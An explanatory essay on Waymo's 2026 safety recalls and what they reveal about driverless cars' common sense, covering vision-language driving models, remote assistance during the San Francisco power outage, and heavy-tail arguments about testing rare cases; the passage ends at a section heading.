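On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The company recalled 3,791 cars, which it said tend to slow down but not stop when they detect a lane flooded like this on faster roads.

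Slowing down is a sensible response to most hazards, because a car that halves its speed hits an obstacle with a quarter of the energy. Deep water is different. A car floats once it displaces its own mass of water, which happens when the water reaches a height above its underside of

$$h = \frac{m}{\rho A}$$

where $m$ is the mass of the car, $\rho$ the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre) and $A$ the area of the underside. Take a car of 2,200 kilograms with an underside of 9 square metres, 17 centimetres above the road. These are round figures for illustration. The formula gives 24 centimetres, so the car floats in water about 41 centimetres deep if none leaks in. It loses grip well before that, because friction depends on how heavily the tyres press on the road. In 29 centimetres of water, the car has already lost about half its weight on the tyres, and a current can start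 to push it sideways.

The formula does not include speed, so a car that enters deep water slowly can still float away. Entering slowly gives the car more time to detect the rising water and back out, but this helps only if the car does so.

A lidar map does not show how deep water is, so the car has to infer the depth, as people do when they look for a kerb that has disappeared, a parked car with water over its wheels, or a dip in the road under a bridge. Waymo does not say which signs its software used or how far away the car was when it detected the water. By the stopping formula, with half a second's delay, a car at 40 mph needs about 50 metres to stop on a wet road. This car had time to slow down, and Waymo's filing describes the fault as a wrong response to water the car had detected, which points to the decision rather than to detection.

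Waymo also does not explain why the fault was limited to faster roads. A plausible explanation is that its designers gave too much weight to the risk of a rear-end crash, which is greater when a car stops in fast traffic.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was still under development and told the company to describe it in an amended report. The restriction relies on people to decide in advance which roads are likely to flood, and does not change how the car interprets water. It is a good precaution against a forecast storm but would not help with a burst water main on a dry day.

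### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had more trouble with construction zones than with water. On 11 April 2026, and five more times on 19 April, its cars drove past signs that closed freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed the lane next to them and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). None of the thirteen events led to an injury or a collision, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

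Unlike a chain between two posts, a row of traffic cones doesn't physically block the way, since a car can fit through the gaps. Drivers treat the row as a barrier because they know what the cones mean. A planner that only avoids solid objects could treat the gaps as a way through, even if its map of occupied space is accurate.

Waymo gives two possible explanations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. The software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo leaves the field for the cause blank. It is more definite about Phoenix, where it says the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs.

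The remedy dealt with both explanations. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June. The new version was meant to:

- recognise freeway construction zones better
- give them more weight relative to other hazards
- slow down when the car detected that it might be in one
- respond better to emergency vehicles there

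Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Slowing down when a closure seems likely is a useful addition, but the car may already be among the workers by then.

#### The recurrence in autumn

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the new recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

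California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, then barred Waymo from driving or testing them on its freeways, in an order that took effect on 11 November (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). A spokesperson called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective action that followed the May events. The order stays in force until Waymo shows the department it has fixed the problem.

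Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November the company filed a second recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 cars with its fifth- or sixth-generation system. Waymo describes the events as unusual and reports no collisions or injuries. According to Rivers, it still had no final fix on 30 November, and keeping the cars off freeways was the interim remedy.

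The problem recurred after the June repair, so the repair was not sufficient. It may still have helped, but this is hard to judge because the fleet grew over the summer and Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly, or how many freeway miles they drove, before and after the update. The update also changed recognition, priorities and speed together, so its mixed results cannot be used to determine which of these was at fault in May.

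The cars hit no one in 24 incursions, which suggests that they could still detect and avoid the people and machines inside the zones. This is only partly reassuring, because road workers rely on the closure to keep traffic out. If one steps backwards into a closed lane, a car at freeway speed may not have room to stop.

### An officer behind an obstruction

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the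 recall.

In the Cruise crash, the software lost track of a pedestrian who was still under the car. In the case of the officer's raised hand, the software had to remember an order to wait until told otherwise, even while a bus passed between the officer and the car. Better detection could not have solved this, because no sensor on the car can see through a bus.

A programmer could tell a car that a police officer has stopped at an intersection to wait until the officer gives a new signal. But officers sometimes leave without giving one, and the car would then block the intersection. A time limit would prevent this, but a slow truck can hide the officer for longer than any limit a designer would like, and the car might then move while the order still stands. Human drivers look at what everyone else is doing. If the cars on either side have started moving and the officer is getting into a patrol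 car, the order has probably ended.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan also points out that the person waving might not be an officer, or that an officer might direct the car onto a freeway where it is not allowed to drive. Each case has an answer that most people would accept, but a designer has to think of the case before writing the answer down.

#### The rolling roadblock

The day after the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, another Waymo car came up behind a traffic break. In a traffic break, a California Highway Patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that somebody can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to get past and moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. This incident contributed to California's order.

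Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California. The first one was confusing, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving about with the lights on evidently did not want to be passed. This is a better example of common sense than knowing the rule would have been, because a driver can work out what to do knowing only that police use their lights to control traffic, and that somebody who keeps moving into your path may want you to stay back.

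The software could presumably detect the patrol car easily, and much of the road beside it was empty. If the planner treated the weaving as erratic driving, it would be reasonable to pass the car quickly and leave plenty of room. Waymo has not explained how its software interpreted the scene, so this is only one possible explanation. On this explanation, the software could have had the patrol car's position, speed and label right and still misjudged the officer's intention.

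### What failed in each recall

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted six recalls up to June 2026, and the two in November bring the total to eight. One recall, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again too early. The table sorts all eight by the stage that failed. "Detection" means registering that something is there, "recognition" means identifying what it is, and "decision" means choosing what to do about it.

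| Filed | Recall | What the cars did | What failed, according to the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 24E-013 | Hit a pickup towed at an angle | Prediction |
| June 2024 | 24E-049 | Hit a utility pole | Recognition or decision: the pole got a low damage score |
| May 2025 | 25E-034 | Hit chains and gates | Detection or decision |
| December 2025 | 25E-084 | Set off too early from behind school buses | Decision |
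| May 2026 | 26E-026 | Drove on into floodwater | Decision |
| June 2026 | 26E-035 | Entered freeway construction zones | Recognition, decision or both |
| November 2026 | 26E-086 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recognition, perhaps decision too |
| November 2026 | Hand signals | Did not stay stopped for an officer | Unclear: the car lost sight of the officer |

Several entries need interpretation. Wilkins quotes the report for 26E-086 as attributing the fault to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. "Failing to avoid" may describe a separate decision error or just the result of the recognition error. The last row is based on press accounts of the filing.

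Detection or recognition failed in one to five of the eight recalls, and the decision failed in two to seven. The ranges are wide because some entries are uncertain. The same eight filings could therefore support either the claim that Waymo's main problem is perception or the claim that it is judgement.

The order of the rows is more informative. The first three recalls involved things a car could hit: a pickup, a pole, and chains or gates. The other five involved situations the car had to interpret, such as a bus with its lights flashing, a flooded road, two sets of lane closures and an officer's hand. The company may have become better at avoiding solid objects, which leaves it with harder problems. The change may also reflect its larger fleet and its move onto freeways, where its cars meet closures they hadn't met before. Eight recalls from one company are too few to distinguish between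 these explanations, and a recall also depends on what the company and the regulator choose to treat as a defect.

None of the eight suggests that a car failed to steer or brake as its software commanded. This supports the premise that control is the better understood part, but it doesn't show which of the other stages is hardest.

### Recognition or judgement?

The flood recall is the best evidence for the view that the remaining failures lie in planning. The car detected the water and classed it as possibly impassable, but drove on. On this view, training on more labelled pictures of floods would not have helped, because the car already had the right label and needed a better rule for acting on it. The school-bus recall has the same pattern, since the cars had stopped or were stopping before they moved off. Raichelgauz draws a similar distinction when he writes that "perception is not understanding".

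The reply is that recognising a situation and knowing what it requires are hard to separate. Consider three descriptions that a perception system might give of the same flood:

1. A flat brown surface covers the lane for 15 metres.
2. Standing water of unknown depth covers the lane.
3. The lane is flooded too deeply to cross.

Suppose the planner stops only when it receives the third description, and perception supplies the second. One engineer could say that perception failed to recognise a dangerous flood, and another that planning failed to treat water of unknown depth as dangerous. They agree about what happened in the car but disagree about which stage should have made the inference, which is a choice about how to divide up the software.

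A closed lane shows the same thing more clearly, because it has no characteristic look. Cones, barrels, an arrow board, a parked truck or a sign half a mile back may mark it. All of these mean that drivers must keep out, and software has no reason to group them until it has learnt this.

Engineers can still partly separate the stages by experiment. They can replay an incident, replace the output of perception with a correct description written by a person, and check whether the planner now does the right thing. If it does, the fault was in perception. As the three descriptions show, the result depends on how much the person is allowed to write, but the test is fair if engineers set that limit in advance. The test works only if the software has a point where they can insert the description, which a single end-to-end network may not have.

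The distinction matters most when priorities conflict. If a car has recognized that the lane on its left is closed and that a truck is drifting in from the right, a better description of the scene will not determine what it should do. Entering the closed lane could even be correct, if the lane is empty and the alternative is a crash. Waymo's reference to "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards suggests that something like this happened on 18 May, though perhaps with a much less serious hazard than a drifting truck. That kind of failure is one of judgement under any reasonable division of the software.

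The argument that recognition limits the safety of driverless cars assumes that rare cases are dangerous mainly because the car misreads them. If "recognition" means only detecting and naming things, the flood recall is a counterexample, and the construction recalls may be too. The recalls fit the argument well if recognition also includes knowing what a situation requires. But the argument then covers much of what engineers call planning, which makes it less useful to a developer deciding whether to improve the sensors, the training data or the rules for choosing an action.

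The premise that recognition has no complete specification holds in either case. Nobody has a full list of what a driver should do about every combination of cones, water and people waving their arms, and each of the 2026 recalls concerned a situation that Waymo had missed or got wrong.

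## Getting common sense from larger models or remote staff

Developers are looking for ways to give driverless cars common sense without writing a rule for every situation. One is to build the driving software on a model already trained on a vast collection of images and text. Another is to have the car send a query to a person in an office.

### From describing a scene to driving through it

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. Most of its training material is unrelated to driving, yet it can usually describe a flooded street or an officer's raised hand. A car needs a path to follow, so developers have to adapt the model to output one. *UniUGP* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, compares several designs. Some write the path as text, and others pick movements from a fixed codebook. Newer ones, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and ByteDance's own model,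 use an additional network to generate a continuous path.

ByteDance's model works roughly like this:

1. A pretrained vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters converts recent camera images and a written instruction into internal lists of numbers.
2. A planning network starts with random numbers in place of a path.
3. The two networks exchange information in each of their shared layers, so the planner can use what the vision-language model has extracted from the scene.
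4. The planning network removes the randomness step by step until a path remains.
5. The vision-language model writes out its reasoning, and a third network can generate a video of what should happen if the car follows the path.

The planning network learns to remove randomness from recorded drives. During training, the software mixes a real path $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\epsilon$$

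Here $\tau$ is the share of the real path in the mixture. The network receives the mixture and has to predict the difference $\epsilon - a$. Subtracting $(1-\tau)$ times that difference from the mixture gives back the real path. Suppose one number in the path is 1, the noise is −0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.2, the difference is −1.6, and $0.2 - 0.5 \times (-1.6) = 1$. Because each attempt starts from different noise, the network can produce one path to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, whereas a network that learns only the average of the two would steer into the obstacle.

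#### The case for broader training

Driving data has the fewest examples of the situations where common sense matters most. Waymo has published 4,021 driving segments chosen to capture events that, according to *UniUGP*, occur in less than 0.003% of daily driving. A model trained only on driving may have had one example of some of these events, or none, while ordinary text and images contain many examples of floods, parades and roadworks. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours largely because they already know how water, children and police officers behave.

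Tesla and Waymo both train one network to go from sensor data to a planned path, which also lets the planner use more of the scene than object boxes and labels. This could help it tell a stop sign held by a road worker from a fixed one.

Written reasoning is meant to help the model use its general knowledge when choosing a path. If a police car ahead is weaving across the freeway, the model might write that the officer is holding traffic back, and then plan to stay behind. Engineers can read this reasoning, unlike the numbers inside a network.

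A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will unfold, often as video. Wayve's GAIA-1 is an early example for driving. A world model can learn from unlabelled driving videos because the next frame serves as the correct answer. It can also show what would follow from a planned action. In ByteDance's design, the video network trains together with the other two, and engineers can switch it off in the car to save computing power.

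However, rare scenes are hard to simulate. A world model trained on few examples of floods may produce a convincing video of a car driving safely through a flood.

### Hidden threats in rare scenes

Developers often score a planner by how far its path strays, on average, from an expert driver's. Straying half a metre towards a cyclist therefore gets the same score as straying half a metre towards an empty shoulder. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, instead asked people whether the planner's departure from the expert's path added a threat. Threats included likely collisions, lane errors and poor driving, and did not have to cause a crash within the few seconds the planned path covered.

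The researchers used 151 scenes from Waymo's collection and 32 types of threat from California's driver handbook. They tested Poutine, which builds on a vision-language model; RAP, a more conventional end-to-end planner; and VMA, their own planner.

| Planner | Average distance from expert's path | Paths that add a threat | Paths with a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
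| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the expert but added threats most often. About half of its threats concerned driving quality, such as a poor manoeuvre, so the 65% is not a rate of near-crashes. It also applies only to scenes chosen for their difficulty. The experiment shows that broad training did not make this planner safe in rare situations. It doesn't show that language models make planners worse, because the researchers had to rebuild Poutine themselves and the gap in collision threats is about 12 scenes.

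The judgements are fairly reliable but not simple to make. Three of the researchers agreed on 79% of the scenes. Annotators from outside the project agreed less because they found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a line drawn on an image. Waymo's collection also includes scores based on human ratings, and 40% of the paths in the top-scoring tenth still added a threat.

The researchers also found that different planners tended to fail in the same scenes, and the sets of threatening paths overlapped by 73%. This overlap is less striking than it sounds, because sets that each cover more than half of the scenes would overlap by about 40% by chance.

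Sun and colleagues also gave general-purpose models the annotators' task. ChatGPT 5.4-Mini caught only 8% of the threatening paths, although every alarm it raised was correct. Qwen3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, caught 46%. A smaller Qwen3.5 model that the researchers had trained on human judgements caught all of them, and three quarters of its alarms were correct. The test set for the trained model was a tenth of the data, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the gap suggests that a general model needs specific training before it can judge what is dangerous on the road, even if it can describe the scene well.

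### Do the written reasons explain the path?

A model that writes "waiting for the pedestrian" should also plan a path on which the car waits, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will. To create training examples, ByteDance gave an advanced model the path that the car later took, had it write the reasoning, and then had people correct the text. The model being trained therefore learns from explanations written after the path was known.

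ByteDance describes its training objective as enforcing logical consistency in the reasoning. The objective's three parts score the next word, the path and the video, but none directly compares the reasoning with the path. The planning network can draw on the camera images as well as the text, so it may produce a good path that has little to do with the stated reasons, or a bad path despite a sensible explanation.

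Engineers can edit the text to test whether a model's written reasons guide its path. They keep the images the same, replace "the lane is closed" with "the lane is open", and check whether the path changes. If it doesn't, the sentence was not guiding the plan. A simpler test is to have a person predict the path from the written reasons alone, then compare that prediction with the model's path. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since a model that misread the scene could produce an explanation and a path that match but are both wrong.

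In a related test, Shin placed an obvious foreign object, such as a yellow star, on chest images and gave them to four models. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. These were not driving scenes, and in Shin's wider set of tests one leading model reliably reported dangers outside its task. Still, the result suggests a problem for engineers who look for perception errors in a model's written reasoning, because a model that doesn't mention a pedestrian may or may not have detected one.

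### Delay, invented objects and shortcuts

Suppose a model in a car produces 50 word fragments a second and its explanation is 50 fragments long. Writing the explanation takes one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, an extra second turned a safe stop into a collision. A designer can let a fast network keep driving while a slower one interprets the scene. That would work for a lane closure visible for ten seconds, but not for the pedestrian.

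Large models also need a lot of computing power, and one way to reduce this is to shrink the images. ByteDance's vision-language model receives images of 224 by 224 pixels. If such an image covered a 60-degree view, the tyre fragment that spanned four pixels at 134 metres would span half a pixel, which is too little detail for general knowledge about tyres to make up for.

Language models also sometimes describe things that are not there. An invented pedestrian would cause a false alarm, and an invented green light could cause a crash. Lidar could show that the pedestrian is not there, but it could not catch the mistake about the light.

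A learned shortcut is harder to spot because it usually gives the right answer. On many stretches of road, the best plan for the next five seconds is to keep the same speed. A planner can therefore score well by copying its own recent motion and largely ignoring what is ahead. Sun and colleagues removed scenes in which the expert kept a steady speed. Simulators can teach another shortcut. If simulated drivers always give way, a planner can learn to push in because doing so never causes a collision.

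Developers may also find it hard to correct a recurring mistake through training. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes this worse, because engineers can't easily tell which examples would change the behaviour. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Waymo had recalled its software over the same problem in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether that recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

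### What remote staff do

Koopman argues that by employing people to handle rare cases, the industry has already conceded that it cannot train for all of them. On this view, a robotaxi service combines computers and people, and could not operate without the people except in tightly limited conditions.

The companies describe a smaller role for their remote staff. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about it. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck acts on this only when it is safe to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is meant to pull off the road by itself. The table also uses figures from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report based on the replies.

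| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |

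Waymo's agents answer questions from the software without watching the cars, and an available agent takes each question and then moves on to another car. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. In its reply, Waymo adds that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone answers, and that it can reject the agents' advice. The company also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, which it had never used outside training.

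Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, and roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines. All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff step in, and the rate can't be worked out from the number of agents. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles in that time, so there are enough agents for a request every three miles, but the actual rate could be far lower. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen substantially. Unless it publishes the rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the cars' common sense comes from the software.

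### Four conditions for remote help

According to Koopman, remote assistance is safe only if four conditions hold:

1. The car knows when to ask.
2. The assistant understands the scene.
3. The assistant has enough time and authority to resolve the problem.
4. The answer is right, since the car may have no way to detect a wrong one.

#### Knowing when to ask

The first condition is hard to meet because learned models tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar things, as when the classifier was 96% sure a mattress was a pedestrian. A model that raises an alarm for only 8% of threatening paths would also be unreliable for deciding when to call for help.

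Cruise's robotaxi failed this condition in 2023, when it drove on with a woman underneath it before its remote staff had connected. A Waymo car did better after it hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, because it stayed put until a person was involved. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost at once, a remote agent called 911, and the agent later directed the car to the kerb. This was an easier case, though, because the child had got up and walked to the kerb.

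A car can also ask for help too often. In principle, it should ask when the expected harm of a mistake is greater than the harm of waiting. Waiting does little harm when an agent answers within seconds, but the length of the wait depends on how many other cars are asking at once.

#### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, however, the software sent a remote agent a request to confirm that the car should proceed, and the car waited for the answer. At about 5 pm these requests began to far exceed their usual number, which left cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55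 pm.

Waymo (2026), in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives 1,593 as the number of cars rather than stops. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

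The city's experience was worse than those figures suggest. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, totaling more than two and a half hours. One employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

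A rough calculation shows how quickly a queue can form. The figures are illustrative, except for the 70 agents and the fleet of 3,000 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can handle 140 requests a minute. In normal traffic, each car asks for help once every half hour, which makes 100 requests a minute and leaves room for 40 more. If 800 cars in a blackout each send an extra request every eight minutes, the total rises to 200 a minute. After five minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and the next car has to wait more than two minutes.

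Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports this, since the cars usually recognised the dark signals and had the right rule for them. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had caused no trouble in smaller outages.

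The outage also shows that the system as a whole lacks common sense. A driver who has passed three dark signals in a row concludes that the power is out and needs no advice about the fourth. Waymo's staff can now draw this conclusion for the cars by marking a region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert at the company.

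This should help in the next power cut. An earthquake would be harder, because cars might meet fallen wires, blocked streets and people in the road at once, and no single message could answer all their requests for help. The connection to the staff may fail too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also disrupted mobile networks. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one could mean moving another first. An agent handling one car at a time may not notice this.

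#### Time and authority

Even with no queue, remote help is too slow for anything urgent. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds. Waymo states that its agents are not there to help avoid collisions. They can therefore supply common sense only to a car that has already slowed down or stopped. A car that passes a row of cones at freeway speed has to recognise the closure by itself.

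Markey's office emphasises network delay and criticises Waymo for using agents abroad, whose delay is 100 milliseconds longer. A car at 65 mph travels about 3 metres in that time. The extra delay would matter a great deal for remote driving, but much less for advice that takes seconds to prepare.

Remote staff's limited authority over the car is a bigger obstacle. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told city supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. KQED also reports that a California law will require companies, from July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Faster contact will not get a stalled car off the road if the operator can only make suggestions.

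Tesla gives its remote staff more power, letting them take control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This could clear a blocked street sooner, but the operator has to rely on what the car transmits. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, writes that Tesla has filed a report on a Model Y crash formally classified as a remote operator collision.

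#### When the answer is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so several human drivers made the same mistake. There was no crash.

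The car met the first condition because it stopped and sent the agent a good question. It also had time to wait. The agent either misunderstood the scene or made a mistake in answering. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images over a slow connection. Neither seems likely, since the agent was in Michigan and the typical delay from Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds.

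All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when an agent suggests a path, because the car can detect a cyclist in the way and reject the route. But the car in Austin had requested help with the signals because its software could not reliably identify them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman gives the similar example of an assistant who tells a car that a red light is green.

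A company could put such questions to two agents and let the car proceed only if both agree it is safe. As with two sensors, this would prevent some errors but not all, because both agents see the same video and would have trouble making out the same bus. Asking two agents would also double the work and lengthen the queue in the next blackout.

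## How rare cases add up

Developers use larger models and remote staff to deal with situations that nobody prepared the car for. The amount of help a fleet needs depends on how many such situations exist and how often each comes up.

### Edge cases and heavy tails

Something is an edge case if it is scarce in the training data, whether or not it looks unusual to a person. Koopman's examples are a heavy parka in summer and an ice cream truck in winter. Anyone would recognise them, but a model's training data may include no pictures of either in that season.

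Some gaps in the training data are easy to fill once somebody notices them. A developer who has collected data only on dry roads and in heavy rain has no examples of a damp road after the rain has stopped, but can collect them in a few mornings of driving. Other cases are missing because they hardly ever happen. Koopman compares them to the grand prize in the Powerball lottery, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million. A sample of a million tickets would almost certainly not include a grand prize winner, so a model trained on that sample would have no evidence that the prize exists.

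Koopman also writes that any mistake by a car with working equipment is an edge case by definition, since the car must have had too little training on whatever it got wrong. That definition is too broad, because if every such mistake counts as an edge case, nobody can test whether edge cases cause most mistakes. A developer can avoid this circularity by counting the training examples of a situation before checking how the car handles it.

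A distribution has a heavy tail when very many individually rare events together make up a large share of the total. Suppose engineers could rank every kind of unusual situation from the most common to the least. In a Zipf distribution, named after a linguist who studied how often words occur, the share of the kind at rank $i$ is

$$p_i \propto i^{-\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. If $\beta$ is 2, 0.006% of encounters fall outside the 10,000 most common kinds. If $\beta$ is 1.25, about 9% do, and almost 3% fall outside the million most common kinds.

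### Two worlds with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds that differ only in how many kinds of unsafe surprise a car can meet. In both, the car meets one such surprise per million miles, and its developer drives a billion test miles and fixes every fault that turns up.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
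| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds found | 100 | 995 |
| Miles between surprises after perfect repairs | Practically no surprises left | 1.01 million |

If a car meets a certain kind of surprise every $m$ miles on average, the chance of not meeting it in $T$ miles is $e^{-T/m}$. With the short list, this chance is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the developer will almost certainly find all 100 kinds. With the long list, it is $e^{-0.01}$, or about 99%, so the developer finds and repairs almost a thousand faults but makes the car only 1% safer.

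Halving the number of surprises in the long-list world would take 69 billion miles of driving, or more than 300 years at Waymo's current pace of about 4 million miles a week. Koopman had already argued more generally, in the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe if the tail of rare cases is heavy.

Assuming perfect repairs is optimistic, as Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows, but imperfect repairs matter less than one might expect. Suppose each repair attempt works half the time. In the short-list world, each kind of surprise occurs about ten times, so the developer gets several more chances to fix it, and surprises still fall by more than 99%. In the long-list world, they fall by 0.5% instead of 1%.

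A more important assumption is that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If every repair also fixed 999 similar kinds, the long list would become 100 groups, and a car would meet each group once every 100 million miles, just as in the short-list world. If each repair fixed 100 kinds in all, a billion miles of testing would reduce the surprises to one per 2.7 million miles. The length of the list therefore depends on the software as well as the road, and most of the disagreement about rare cases is about how far a repair generalises.

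### The curse of rarity

Even after a developer has recorded a rare case, the model still has to learn from it. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains why this is hard. Training a neural network involves using a batch of examples to estimate which change to the network's weights would improve its performance. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples is relevant to safety, the rest contribute nothing useful on average but still add random error to the estimate.

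Liu and Feng compare this estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. Both are correct on average, but their variances differ:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}}{\rho}$$

If one example in a million matters, including the ordinary examples makes the variance of an estimate at least a million times greater and its typical error at least a thousand times greater. A developer could average out the errors with more data, but would need a million times as much.

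The result assumes that, on average, the model learns nothing about safety from ordinary examples, and that these examples are about as noisy as the rare ones. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still random. The first is too strict for a whole car, since seeing people walk helps it recognise a person who has fallen over. The calculation fits the last stage of training best, when the model has little left to learn from ordinary traffic.

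Picking out the relevant examples is also harder than collecting crashes. Liu and Feng point out that the model needs near misses as well, because it must learn what drivers who avoided a crash did differently. Even in a recording of a crash, the first minute may contain nothing to learn from.

Liu and Feng also describe a "dilemma zone". A developer needs a large fleet to collect enough rare events, but cannot responsibly deploy one until the cars can handle those events. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because Waymo has driven over 200 million miles. But human drivers travel about 100 million miles per fatal crash, so even Waymo's mileage provides little experience of the worst events. They suggest collecting data from ordinary cars as well. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year and have some 6 million crashes. Tesla collects data this way, much as it planned to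 do for radar in 2016.

### Mobileye's case against more of the same data

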